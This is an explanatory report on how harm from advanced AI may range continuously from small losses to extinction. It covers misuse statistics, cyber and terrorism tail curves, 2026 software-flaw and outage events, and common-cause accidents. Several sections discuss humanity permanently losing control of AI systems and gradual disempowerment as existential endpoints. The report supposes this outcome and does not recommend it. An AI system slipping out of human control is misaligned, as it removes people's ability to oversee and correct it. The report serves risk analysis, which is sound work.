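# Sources of continuous, graded harm from advanced AI

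## What it means for harm to be graded

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, could do harm of very different sizes. A faulty system might cost one company a week's revenue. Someone might use a capable system to make a pathogen that kills millions. In the worst cases that researchers discuss, everyone dies, or people permanently lose any say over their future. Harm is graded, or continuous, when every size between the smallest and the largest has a real chance of occurring.

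Some people expect advanced AI to lead to a very good or a very bad future, with little chance of anything in between. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an undated personal essay, describes a deliberately simplified version of this view, in which one extremely powerful system arrives and then either everyone dies or something close to utopia follows. The essayist's own forecast covers the whole range, partly because they expect AI to improve gradually and the future to remain a compromise among many parties. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss) is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He thought the concept was less useful if they vary continuously.

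### Describing a spread of harm

Severity is the size of a harm in a stated unit, such as deaths or dollars, and is separate from probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the usual point that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. An exceedance curve combines severity and probability by giving, for every size x, the probability that harm will be at least x.

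Insurers use these curves for natural disasters. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives an example in which a category 5 hurricane has a 0.3% chance of striking in a given year and would cause a loss of 15 million. A category 4 storm has a 0.6% chance and would cause a loss of 8 million, and so on down to category 1, at 4% and 1 million. The chance of losing at least 15 million is therefore 0.3%, at least 8 million 0.9%, at least 5 million about 2%, and at least 1 million 8.7%. Multiplying each category's loss by its probability and adding the results gives an average loss of 278,000 a year. Category 2 storms contribute 90,000 of that and category 5 storms only 45,000, so storms in the middle of the range account for more of the expected loss than those at the top.

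Those losses span a factor of fifteen. Other harms span a factor of a million, and then a few events at the far end can outweigh all the rest. A heavy tail is an exceedance curve that falls slowly enough for this to happen. The standard model is a power law:

P(harm ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−a)

Here m is the smallest size the law covers, and a is the tail index. If a is 2, an event ten times larger is a hundred times rarer. If a is 1, it is only ten times rarer. A lower a means a heavier tail. (Many papers report the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1.)

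Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives how top-heavy such a distribution is. When a is above 1, the largest events, making up a fraction P of all events, account for a share P^(1 − 1/a) of the total harm. The worst 1% of events would do 10% of the harm if a = 2, and about two thirds of it if a = 1.1. When a is 1 or below, the average is infinite. In practice, an average of past events is then a poor guide, because the next very large event can change it greatly.

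No real harm is infinite, though, and deaths are capped at the number of people alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million because the largest plagues dominate the total. Their estimate of the tail corresponds to an a of about 0.6, which taken literally implies an infinite average. To account for the cap, they rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population mapped to infinity, fitted the tail on that scale and converted the result back. This gave an average of about 7 million deaths per epidemic. The raw mean was too low because the historical record does not yet include the worst epidemics that the fitted curve allows.

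A two-peaked distribution has most of its probability near little harm and near total harm. The table below compares it with the other shapes, using invented numbers for an event that has killed at least 1,000 people in a world of 8 billion. In the thin-tailed case, deaths beyond the first 1,000 follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10,000. The heavy-tailed case is a power law with a = 0.5, cut off at 8 billion. In the two-peaked case, there is a 99% chance that between 1,000 and 10,000 people die and a 1% chance that everyone dies.

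| Chance of at least this many deaths | Thin-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 32% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | almost 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 billion | almost 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8 billion (everyone) | almost 0 | 0.035% | 1% |
| Median toll | 7,900 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Average toll | 11,000 | 5.7 million | 80 million |

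The medians are close together, but the averages differ by a factor of up to 7,000. Extinction is also possible in the heavy-tailed case and accounts for about half of its average death toll. Nearly all the rest comes from events that kill more than ten million people but leave survivors, which have zero probability in the two-peaked case.

It may take many events to learn which case is true. After twenty events in the two-peaked world, there is still an 82% chance that the 1% outcome has not happened, in which case the record would look reassuringly thin-tailed. Power laws are hard to identify even from good data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, warn that large events are so rare and erratic that the tail is hard to estimate, and that common fitting methods don't show whether the data follow a power law. Newman drew a million random numbers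 from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, and an ordinary straight-line fit gave an exponent of 2.26. Advanced AI has no long record of disasters to fit, so anyone who assigns it a tail index is relying on data from epidemics, wars or some other history.

### Event, cumulative and final harm

A curve also has to be defined for a particular kind of harm. Event harm is the harm of one incident, cumulative harm is the total over a period, and final harm describes the state in which humanity ends up.

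Insurers use one curve for the largest single loss in a year and another for the year's total losses. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* illustrates the difference with ten simulated years of ten losses each. The largest loss in year three was bigger than the largest in year nine (1,713 against 1,644), but year nine had the bigger total (5,400 against 4,590). The two curves are nearly the same only when there is rarely more than one loss in a year.

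The choice has practical effects in AI law. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If a thousand separate incidents each killed 40 people and did little other harm, 40,000 people would die, but none of the incidents would meet that threshold.

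Final harm can be all or nothing even when event harm and cumulative harm are graded. Suppose that over the next century AI accidents and attacks come in every size from ten deaths to a hundred million, and that the century's total could fall almost anywhere in a similarly wide range. Societies rebuild after every disaster, except that there is a one in ten chance that they permanently lose control of their AI systems. Three centuries later, people either run their own affairs, with the disasters long past, or have no influence over anything important. Someone who predicts harm of every size and someone who predicts all or nothing could both accept every number in this example, because the first is counting casualties and the second is considering the final outcome.

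An all-or-nothing event can also lead to graded final harm. A small group either seizes permanent control of the world or fails to, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the society a permanent dictator built could be terrible, excellent or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. Distinguishing the event from the final harm does not resolve the whole dispute, since people also disagree about whether the distribution of final harm has two peaks.

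### The problem of units

Even with the subject settled, two people can draw different curves because they measure different things. Definitions of "catastrophe", for example, vary so widely that the word means little without a stated threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still called the foundation of its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, as examples of catastrophic scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual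 recovery. That threshold, roughly 800 million people, is 16 million times California's threshold of 50, though it includes everyone affected, while California counts only the dead and seriously injured.

It is also hard to convert between deaths and dollars. If California's two thresholds are treated as equivalent, one death or serious injury equates to $20 million, while the same calculation with OpenAI's thresholds gives something nearer $100 million. Neither document presents these figures as a conversion rate, and a dollar threshold may be there only to catch harms that kill nobody. But anyone who wants to plot both kinds of damage on a single curve has to choose a rate, and that choice can change which events look large.

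Control is even harder to grade because it has no natural unit. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the state of the world by three separate things: whether humans survive, how much of civilization's capacity remains, and how much meaningful influence people have. They rate influence from 0 to 1, but note that this scale is uncalibrated and that the three need not share a scale. Measured by deaths, a world where two billion people die and the survivors rebuild is far worse than one where nobody dies but people permanently lose all influence, but the order reverses when the measure is lasting control. A claim that AI harm is graded is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a unit.

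### Catastrophe and its extreme endpoints

A catastrophe is a very large harm that may be recoverable, while extinction is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a disaster could kill billions and fall short of extinction if some people survived. They add that anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why scattered populations in different circumstances would all die.

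An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian government might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently and keep most people in misery. Greaves also notes that extinction must come early to count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity cannot outlast the universe.

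The concept is awkward to apply because it requires permanence. If a regime took over the world with AI's help and looked unshakeable, people at the time could not know that it would last, and if it fell after a decade, it would not have destroyed the long-term future. Greaves therefore considers a definition based on the loss of expected value, under which an event can qualify because of what it makes likely. On either definition, people would still have to forecast the final harm long after they could count the deaths.

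Permanent disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence over its future, with no realistic way to regain it. People might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as an existential endpoint when it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, and they admit that this involves a moral judgment about which kinds of influence matter. Greaves, however, allows that humanity's replacement by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if that species flourished. Someone who accepts this could regard a particular case of permanent disempowerment as a total loss of control but not an existential catastrophe.

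Humanity could reach these endpoints without a disaster along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the probability of an existential outcome into the part that comes with a civilization-scale catastrophe and the part that comes without one. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 20%, and one in ten of those catastrophes leads to an existential endpoint. That contributes 2%. If there is a further 3% chance that people lose control gradually, without a catastrophe, the total is 5%, and any curve of disasters would leave out most of it.

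### Five sources of graded harm

Five things could lead to harms between small losses and these endpoints. People may use AI to attack others, with the number of victims limited by the attackers' skills and materials and by the targets' defences. Accidents may accumulate over the years, or many systems may fail together because they depend on the same component. Rival powers may fight each other with advanced AI, and wars have the heaviest tail of the twelve quantities that Newman fitted, with a tail index of 0.8 for battle deaths relative to population between 1816 and 1980. People may hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit until they cannot take them back, which is an "accumulative" rather than a "decisive" existential risk in a distinction that Chin reports. Slow AI progress does no damage by itself, but it may prolong the period in which AI can cause catastrophes and cannot yet take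 control from humanity.

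## Misuse whose reach is limited

Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with AI's help, as in fraud, hacking or an attack with a weapon. The harm to expect over a period is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average reach of a success

Reach is the harm done by one successful attack. If a thousand criminals each make one attempt in a year, 5% succeed, and each success harms 20 people on average, the expected total is 1,000 victims. Doubling any of these three numbers doubles the total. But more attempts would mostly add small attacks, like most of the existing ones, whereas greater reach could produce attacks larger than any on record.

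### What limits reach

Most attacks harm few people because each additional victim takes the attacker more work. Someone with a knife has to get close to each victim, and a telephone fraudster has to make each call. Money limits how many helpers and machines an attacker can use, and skill limits how difficult a target they can attack. They also need access, whether to a building, a dangerous material or an account with the right permissions. Defenders limit the harm by repairing software, guarding likely targets and treating the injured. They are also more likely to detect a larger plot, because it takes longer and leaves more traces.

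AI loosens some of these limits more than others. A capable model can explain a technical problem, write code and hold thousands of conversations at once, so it can replace skill and some paid help, but it cannot supply controlled materials. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this contrast in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on Windows on Theory. Information alone is not enough for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because attackers must also obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it without anyone noticing. Barak points out that such attacks are very rare, while individuals, criminal gangs and states routinely carry out cyberattacks.

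### Attacks that spread by themselves

Computer worms and pathogens escape many of these limits because victims spread them without further effort by the attacker. Suppose each infected computer or person infects R others on average. If R is 0.5, one initial infection leads to an average of 2 infections in total, including the first. The average total is 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of new hosts or people slow it down. If R is 2, the twentieth generation alone contains about a million infections.

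A small change in R, such as from 0.9 to 1.1, can therefore raise the number of victims from a handful to millions. The sizes of many outbreaks can still form a smooth range, partly because many outbreaks die out early by chance even when R is above 1. When R is exactly 1, the standard theory gives a power law with a tail index of 0.5. This is close to the 0.6 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for historical epidemics, though the match may be a coincidence.

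People also change their behaviour as an outbreak grows, which lowers R. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies that the NotPetya malware had not yet reached began switching off their computers as word of it spread. It also cites a comparison of 61 models of COVID-19, in which the models that ignored people's reactions to the disease did worst. How far a self-spreading agent gets depends mostly on how many hosts share the same weakness and how quickly people respond, and much less on the attacker's budget.

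### The record of terrorist attacks

Terrorism provides a long record of deliberate violence, mostly by small groups. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) studied a database of attacks since 1968 in which each entry covers one target in one city on one day. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed about four people on average, and the worst, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Attacks that killed a dozen people and attacks that killed hundreds followed the same power law. Clauset and his colleagues concluded that, at least statistically, the largest attacks need no separate explanation.

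*Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For the 994 that killed ten or more people, the density exponent was about 2.4, which means a tail index of about 1.4. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times rarer. As a rough estimate, the chance that an attack with at least ten deaths kills 2,749 or more, the death toll used for 9/11, is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. Across 994 attacks, that gives 0.38 expected attacks at least that deadly and a 32% chance of at least one.

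Their main estimate allows for uncertainty about the curve. They removed the 9/11 attack on New York from the data, drew thousands of new samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each sample and averaged the results. They used a power law and two other distributions whose tails eventually fall faster, since the data could not rule any of them out. The estimated chance of at least one attack as deadly as 9/11 over the forty years was between 11% and 35%. 9/11 was therefore not a statistical outlier, even though it killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in the data.

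A second source, the Global Terrorism Database, gives a steeper curve. Its density exponent is 2.91 for attacks that killed at least 39 people, so the tail index is about 1.9 and a tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about 80 times rarer. Yet the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack was higher than with the first source, at 53%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%. This database lists almost three times as many deadly attacks, and many of the resampled fits gave a lower exponent, near 2.4. The power law also fits these data poorly, perhaps because many recorded death tolls are round numbers. The slope is therefore quite uncertain, but a very large attack is plausible under both databases.

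The chance of a very deadly attack also depends on how often attacks occur. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard's power-law model gave a 12% chance of another attack as deadly as 9/11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 46% if there were 2,000, and 94% if there were 10,000. These forecasts assume that the distribution of attack sizes stays the same, but new technology could change it.

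A version of the model that treats each weapon type separately gives explosives a 37% chance of producing at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007, and chemical and biological weapons a 2.3% chance. Chemical and biological weapons have the heavier tail, but attacks of any size with them have been so rare that explosives still account for most of the estimated risk. If AI made attempts with biological weapons more common, the 2.3% figure would understate the future risk.

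### Why the sizes follow a curve

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) discusses two possible explanations for the power law. In one, the potential severity of a plot grows roughly exponentially with the time its planners spend on it, but the authorities and ordinary attrition stop most plots before they become large.

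A simplified model shows how AI could change the tail of the severity distribution. If a plot's potential death toll grows exponentially at rate g and plots fail at rate s, the share that survives to reach a toll of x is proportional to x^(−s/g), so the tail index is s/g. With an index of 1.4, about 38% of plots survive each doubling of their potential death toll. If AI let planners double the toll in half the time while the police worked no faster, the index would fall to 0.7 and about 62% would survive each doubling. Attacks ten times as deadly would then be about 5 times rarer, instead of 25. If AI also sped up detection by the same factor, the index would stay at 1.4.

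The other explanation is a model which assumes that terrorist cells merge and break up at random, and that an attack's severity is proportional to the number of people in the cell. Regardless of how cells break up, the model produces a density exponent of 2.5, close to the observed 2.4. If this explanation is right, the number of committed people a group can hold together limits its reach, and AI systems that did the work of extra members would weaken that limit. Clauset and Wiegel caution that the model's assumptions may be unrealistic and that nobody has tested them systematically. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) calls the smoothness of the worldwide distribution a puzzle, given how much chance and local politics affect each attack.

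### Cyber losses

Henderson and colleagues looked for a similar curve in cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Using a language model, they found more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion, which they call "cyber kittens". They took four larger events, or "cyber cats", from a published list: the MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK Global attacks, and a faulty CrowdStrike software update, which was an accident.

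They measured each event by the number of organisations that filed claims, giving more weight to years with fewer claims in the data. They could not use losses directly, because claims exclude losses below the policy's deductible or above its limit, and some claims were still open. Victim counts are an imperfect substitute. All four large events ranked in the top ten, but CDK Global came only seventh, and they accept that two events with the same number of victims could differ tenfold in cost.

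The counts fit a power law with a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail index of 0.74. An event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer, and the reported general range is 5 to 7 times. This tail is much heavier than terrorism's, though counts of organisations and deaths are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that thousands of organisations depend on the same software and suppliers, so an attacker who gets into one product can reach many of its customers.

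This curve predicts an event the size of MOVEit, the largest in the data, about every 4 years. It predicts one ten times larger every 28 years and one a hundred times larger, with a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion, every 206 years. Five years of claims are weak evidence about an event of that size, and the standard deviation of the 206-year figure is 621 years. Two alternative curves with thinner tails fitted slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin, and would make such an event even rarer.

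Other evidence suggests that large events could be more common than the model predicts. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list of past cyber catastrophes has nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much, while the model would predict about one. The authors reply that 82% of all losses on that list date from 1998 to 2004. They also note that a $200 billion loss would have precedent for insurers, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more. On these figures, even a very rare cyberattack would cause a severe but recoverable economic loss.

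### More attacks, a heavier tail or a higher cap

AI could change curves like these in three ways. It could increase the frequency of attacks of every size by the same proportion. It could make the tail heavier, with a lower index, so that large attacks make up a bigger share of the total. It could also raise the cap, allowing attacks larger than the previous maximum, for example if a group that could previously reach only one city acquired a pathogen that spreads.

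The importance of the cap depends on the tail index. Suppose the smallest loss is 1, losses follow a power law, and any loss that would exceed the cap C counts as exactly C. The average loss is then

1 + (C^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a)

| Tail index (a) | Average with cap of 100 | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.10 | 3.44 | 3.49 |
| 1.2 | 4.01 | 5.21 | 5.68 |
| 0.75 | 9.65 | 37.0 | 123 |

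Raising the cap from 100 to 10,000 almost quadruples the average loss, to 37, when the index is 0.75, which is close to the estimate for cyber events. Only one loss in a thousand reaches the new cap, but those losses contribute 10 of the 37. With an index of 1.4, as for terrorism, the same change raises the average by only 11%, because only about one loss in 400,000 reaches the new cap.

Doubling the number of attacks would therefore do far more harm than raising the cap a hundredfold if the index is 1.4, but less if it is 0.75. Lowering the index also has a larger effect when the cap is higher. Moving from 1.4 to 0.75 triples the average when the cap is 100 and multiplies it by nearly 11 when the cap is 10,000.

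More attacks also make the worst one bigger, because there are more chances for an extreme result. Below the cap, the typical size of the largest of n attacks grows as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. Doubling n multiplies that size by about 1.6 if a is 1.4 and by about 2.5 if a is 0.75.

### Software flaws in 2026

The clearest recent change is the rise in known software flaws, which the industry records in a public catalogue as CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count put the total at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

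Software flaws do no harm until attackers exploit them, and attackers exploit few. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and the share was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been found by AI tools, or 1.3%, so flaws that AI finds do not seem unusually dangerous.

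Exploitation of software flaws is growing much more slowly than discovery, but attacks can still increase even as the share of flaws exploited falls. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, up 45% on 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year and a 37% rise in additions to the government list. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

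The steady 1.4% may make the situation look slightly better than it is. Attackers need time to exploit a newly published flaw, so when publication surges, the number of exploited flaws will lag behind. CyberScoop (2026) reports that attackers are also getting faster, with the average time from publication to exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

These counts mostly measure the number of attacks and give little information about the most harmful ones, because a flaw in an obscure router counts the same as one in a product that thousands of companies use. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small set of high-impact flaws. The total could therefore grow slowly while the worst attacks became larger, and only data on victims or losses would show this change.

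### How much AI helps attackers

AI's contribution to the attacks themselves is harder to establish. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The researchers say that hackers are getting better at using AI to work out which flaws a software update repairs. Attackers can then target anyone who has not yet installed the update. But the researchers say only that it is "possible" this is now easier or more efficient than finding unknown flaws.

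One of their examples shows how little time defenders may have. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. The example does not establish that the attackers used AI, and groups like these exploited newly published flaws before current models existed.

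AI also produces a great deal of useless attack material. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of published exploit demonstrations. By mid-August 2026, the team had examined more than 17,800 demonstrations and write-ups, already 87% of the previous year's total. AI-written fakes had become common for well-known flaws, and the team most often rejected entries because they contained no working code. Counts of published attack code can therefore overstate what attackers can do.

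The evidence so far suggests that AI has done more to find flaws than to exploit them, a view that a VulnCheck researcher also took in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). It also suggests that attacks have become faster and somewhat more frequent. None of these studies compares similar attackers with and without AI, so they cannot measure how much of the change AI caused.

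### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). Binance says the operation began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered download to get into two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money.

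People disagree about AI's part in this. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool, which the attackers used on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps, such as a fake recruiter and reused passwords, were familiar, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Both accounts can be true, since AI may have made the preparation easier or more convincing even if skilled people could have done all of it. In that case, its main effect would be to let the same group attempt more thefts.

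The size of the loss had more to do with access. A months-long intrusion paid off because a few computers gave access to billions of dollars, and Segal lists an overly broad permission among the causes. The loss also couldn't exceed the amount the intruders could reach. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports Binance's statement that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. This limited the damage to its customers.

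The theft is also evidence against an assumption in the insurance study, which appeared in early September. Henderson and colleagues expected the largest cyber losses to involve many victims, and they excluded events with only one. Binance alone lost more than three times the $1.7 billion they estimated for the costliest event in their data. A curve based on victim counts would miss such losses entirely, though a single theft does not disprove the fitted curve.

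### Whether defenders can keep up

Barak argues in Windows on Theory that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies have neglected security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in more money than repairs. Cheap AI programming weakens that trade-off, and hospitals and town halls that can't afford a security team could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks around the clock. Cisco's researchers also expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code.

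Both arguments concern the longer run. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, and in the meantime they can use each newly published flaw against organisations that are slow to update. If this view is right, cyber harm would rise for some years and then fall back, and the worst losses would depend on how many organisations still have the same unpatched flaw.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Many people may already be able to get the necessary materials and equipment, so lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle, and AI can supply that knowledge. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Barak expects this to help only for a while, because freely available models keep improving. He would use that time to develop early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and stricter screening of DNA orders. The first three would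 also help against natural pandemics. All four would lower an attack's chance of success or limit its reach, so they would reduce the harm even if the number of attempts rose.

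## Accidents that add up or strike together

Accidents cause unintended harm, so they don't depend on an attacker's skill or budget. Many small, separate failures can add up over the years. One fault can also bring down many systems at once when they all depend on the same thing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The same average, very different years

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, 10 systems fail each year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures. About one year in 300 has 20 or more.

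Now suppose all 1,000 firms rely on one provider's model and fail only when it does, which again has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average is still 10 failures a year, but the harm is no longer graded. In 99 years out of 100 no firm fails, and in the remaining year all 1,000 do.

Most real dependence lies between these extremes, and the table adds two such cases. In the first, all firms share a pressure, such as a rush to install updates. In one year out of ten, this pressure raises each firm's chance of failing from 0.5% to 5.5%. In the second, three providers each serve a third of the firms and fail independently.

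| Arrangement | Average failures | Chance of 20 or more | Chance of 300 or more | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Shared bad years | 10 | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Three providers | 10 | 3% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| One provider | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Moving from one provider to three makes large failures three times as likely, but each is nearly always a third of the size. With hundreds of shared suppliers, some with ten customers and some with a million, failures could be almost any size. The harm would then be graded again, though probably with a heavy tail like that of cyber losses.

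A firm can also keep a second provider as a backup. If each has a 1% chance of being down when the firm needs it, and their failures are independent, both are down one time in 10,000. Nuclear engineers often correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which assumes that some fraction of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other. If that fraction is 10%, the chance of losing both is about 0.1%, roughly eleven times higher than if the failures were independent.

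### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come from the structure of a system rather than from one bad part or careless person. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. He called it tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. He expected small faults in a system with both properties to combine into a serious accident sooner or later. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inherent in the system, however rare.

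Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

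Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, raised the main objection to Perrow's theory. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that ran them for years with very few serious accidents. The staff trained constantly, kept spare capacity and let junior people stop an operation. Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a good record can hide how close an organisation has come to disaster, and he documented a series of near misses with American nuclear weapons. Perrow's theory is also difficult to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling.

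The objection is strongest where one organisation is in charge. Officers on an aircraft carrier can halt flight operations, but nobody has similar authority over thousands of firms whose programs trade with each other.

Automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading then gave buyers time to return, and share prices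 regained much of their loss within about 20 minutes.

The cause is still disputed, partly because US prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. But the selling program did roughly what its designers intended, as Perrow would have predicted, and a very simple brake was enough to limit the damage.

### Shared software and shared pressure

The clearest recent common-cause failure was on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of the total. The airlines, hospitals and banks affected often had nothing in common except this supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest US companies, excluding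 Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The loss to the whole economy was moderate, even though the failure could be close to total for a firm that relied on CrowdStrike.

In November 2026, a string of outages raised suspicion of another common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun rolling out in the summer. Two days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours because work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an older system with data, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). A software bug at JPMorgan Chase then delayed transactions at several large banks,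 and an internal update disrupted Apple's services. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

AI contributed more clearly, though indirectly, to an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some of the agency's systems had not come back up after staff patched them.

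Clayton also told Congress that the incidents were "unrelated". *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative James Walkinshaw instead blamed a general rush to patch software. Both views could be right, because the same pressure may have made several of the outages more likely even if they had no fault in common, as in the "shared bad years" row of the table. But the FAA was replacing cables, and Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for, so a rush to patch probably explains only some of the outages.

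### What incident records show

Most AI accidents never make the news, and in most cases nobody has to report them. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports from the public and experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. Its current scale, described in the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count under several types, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so adding up the counts would give a misleading total.

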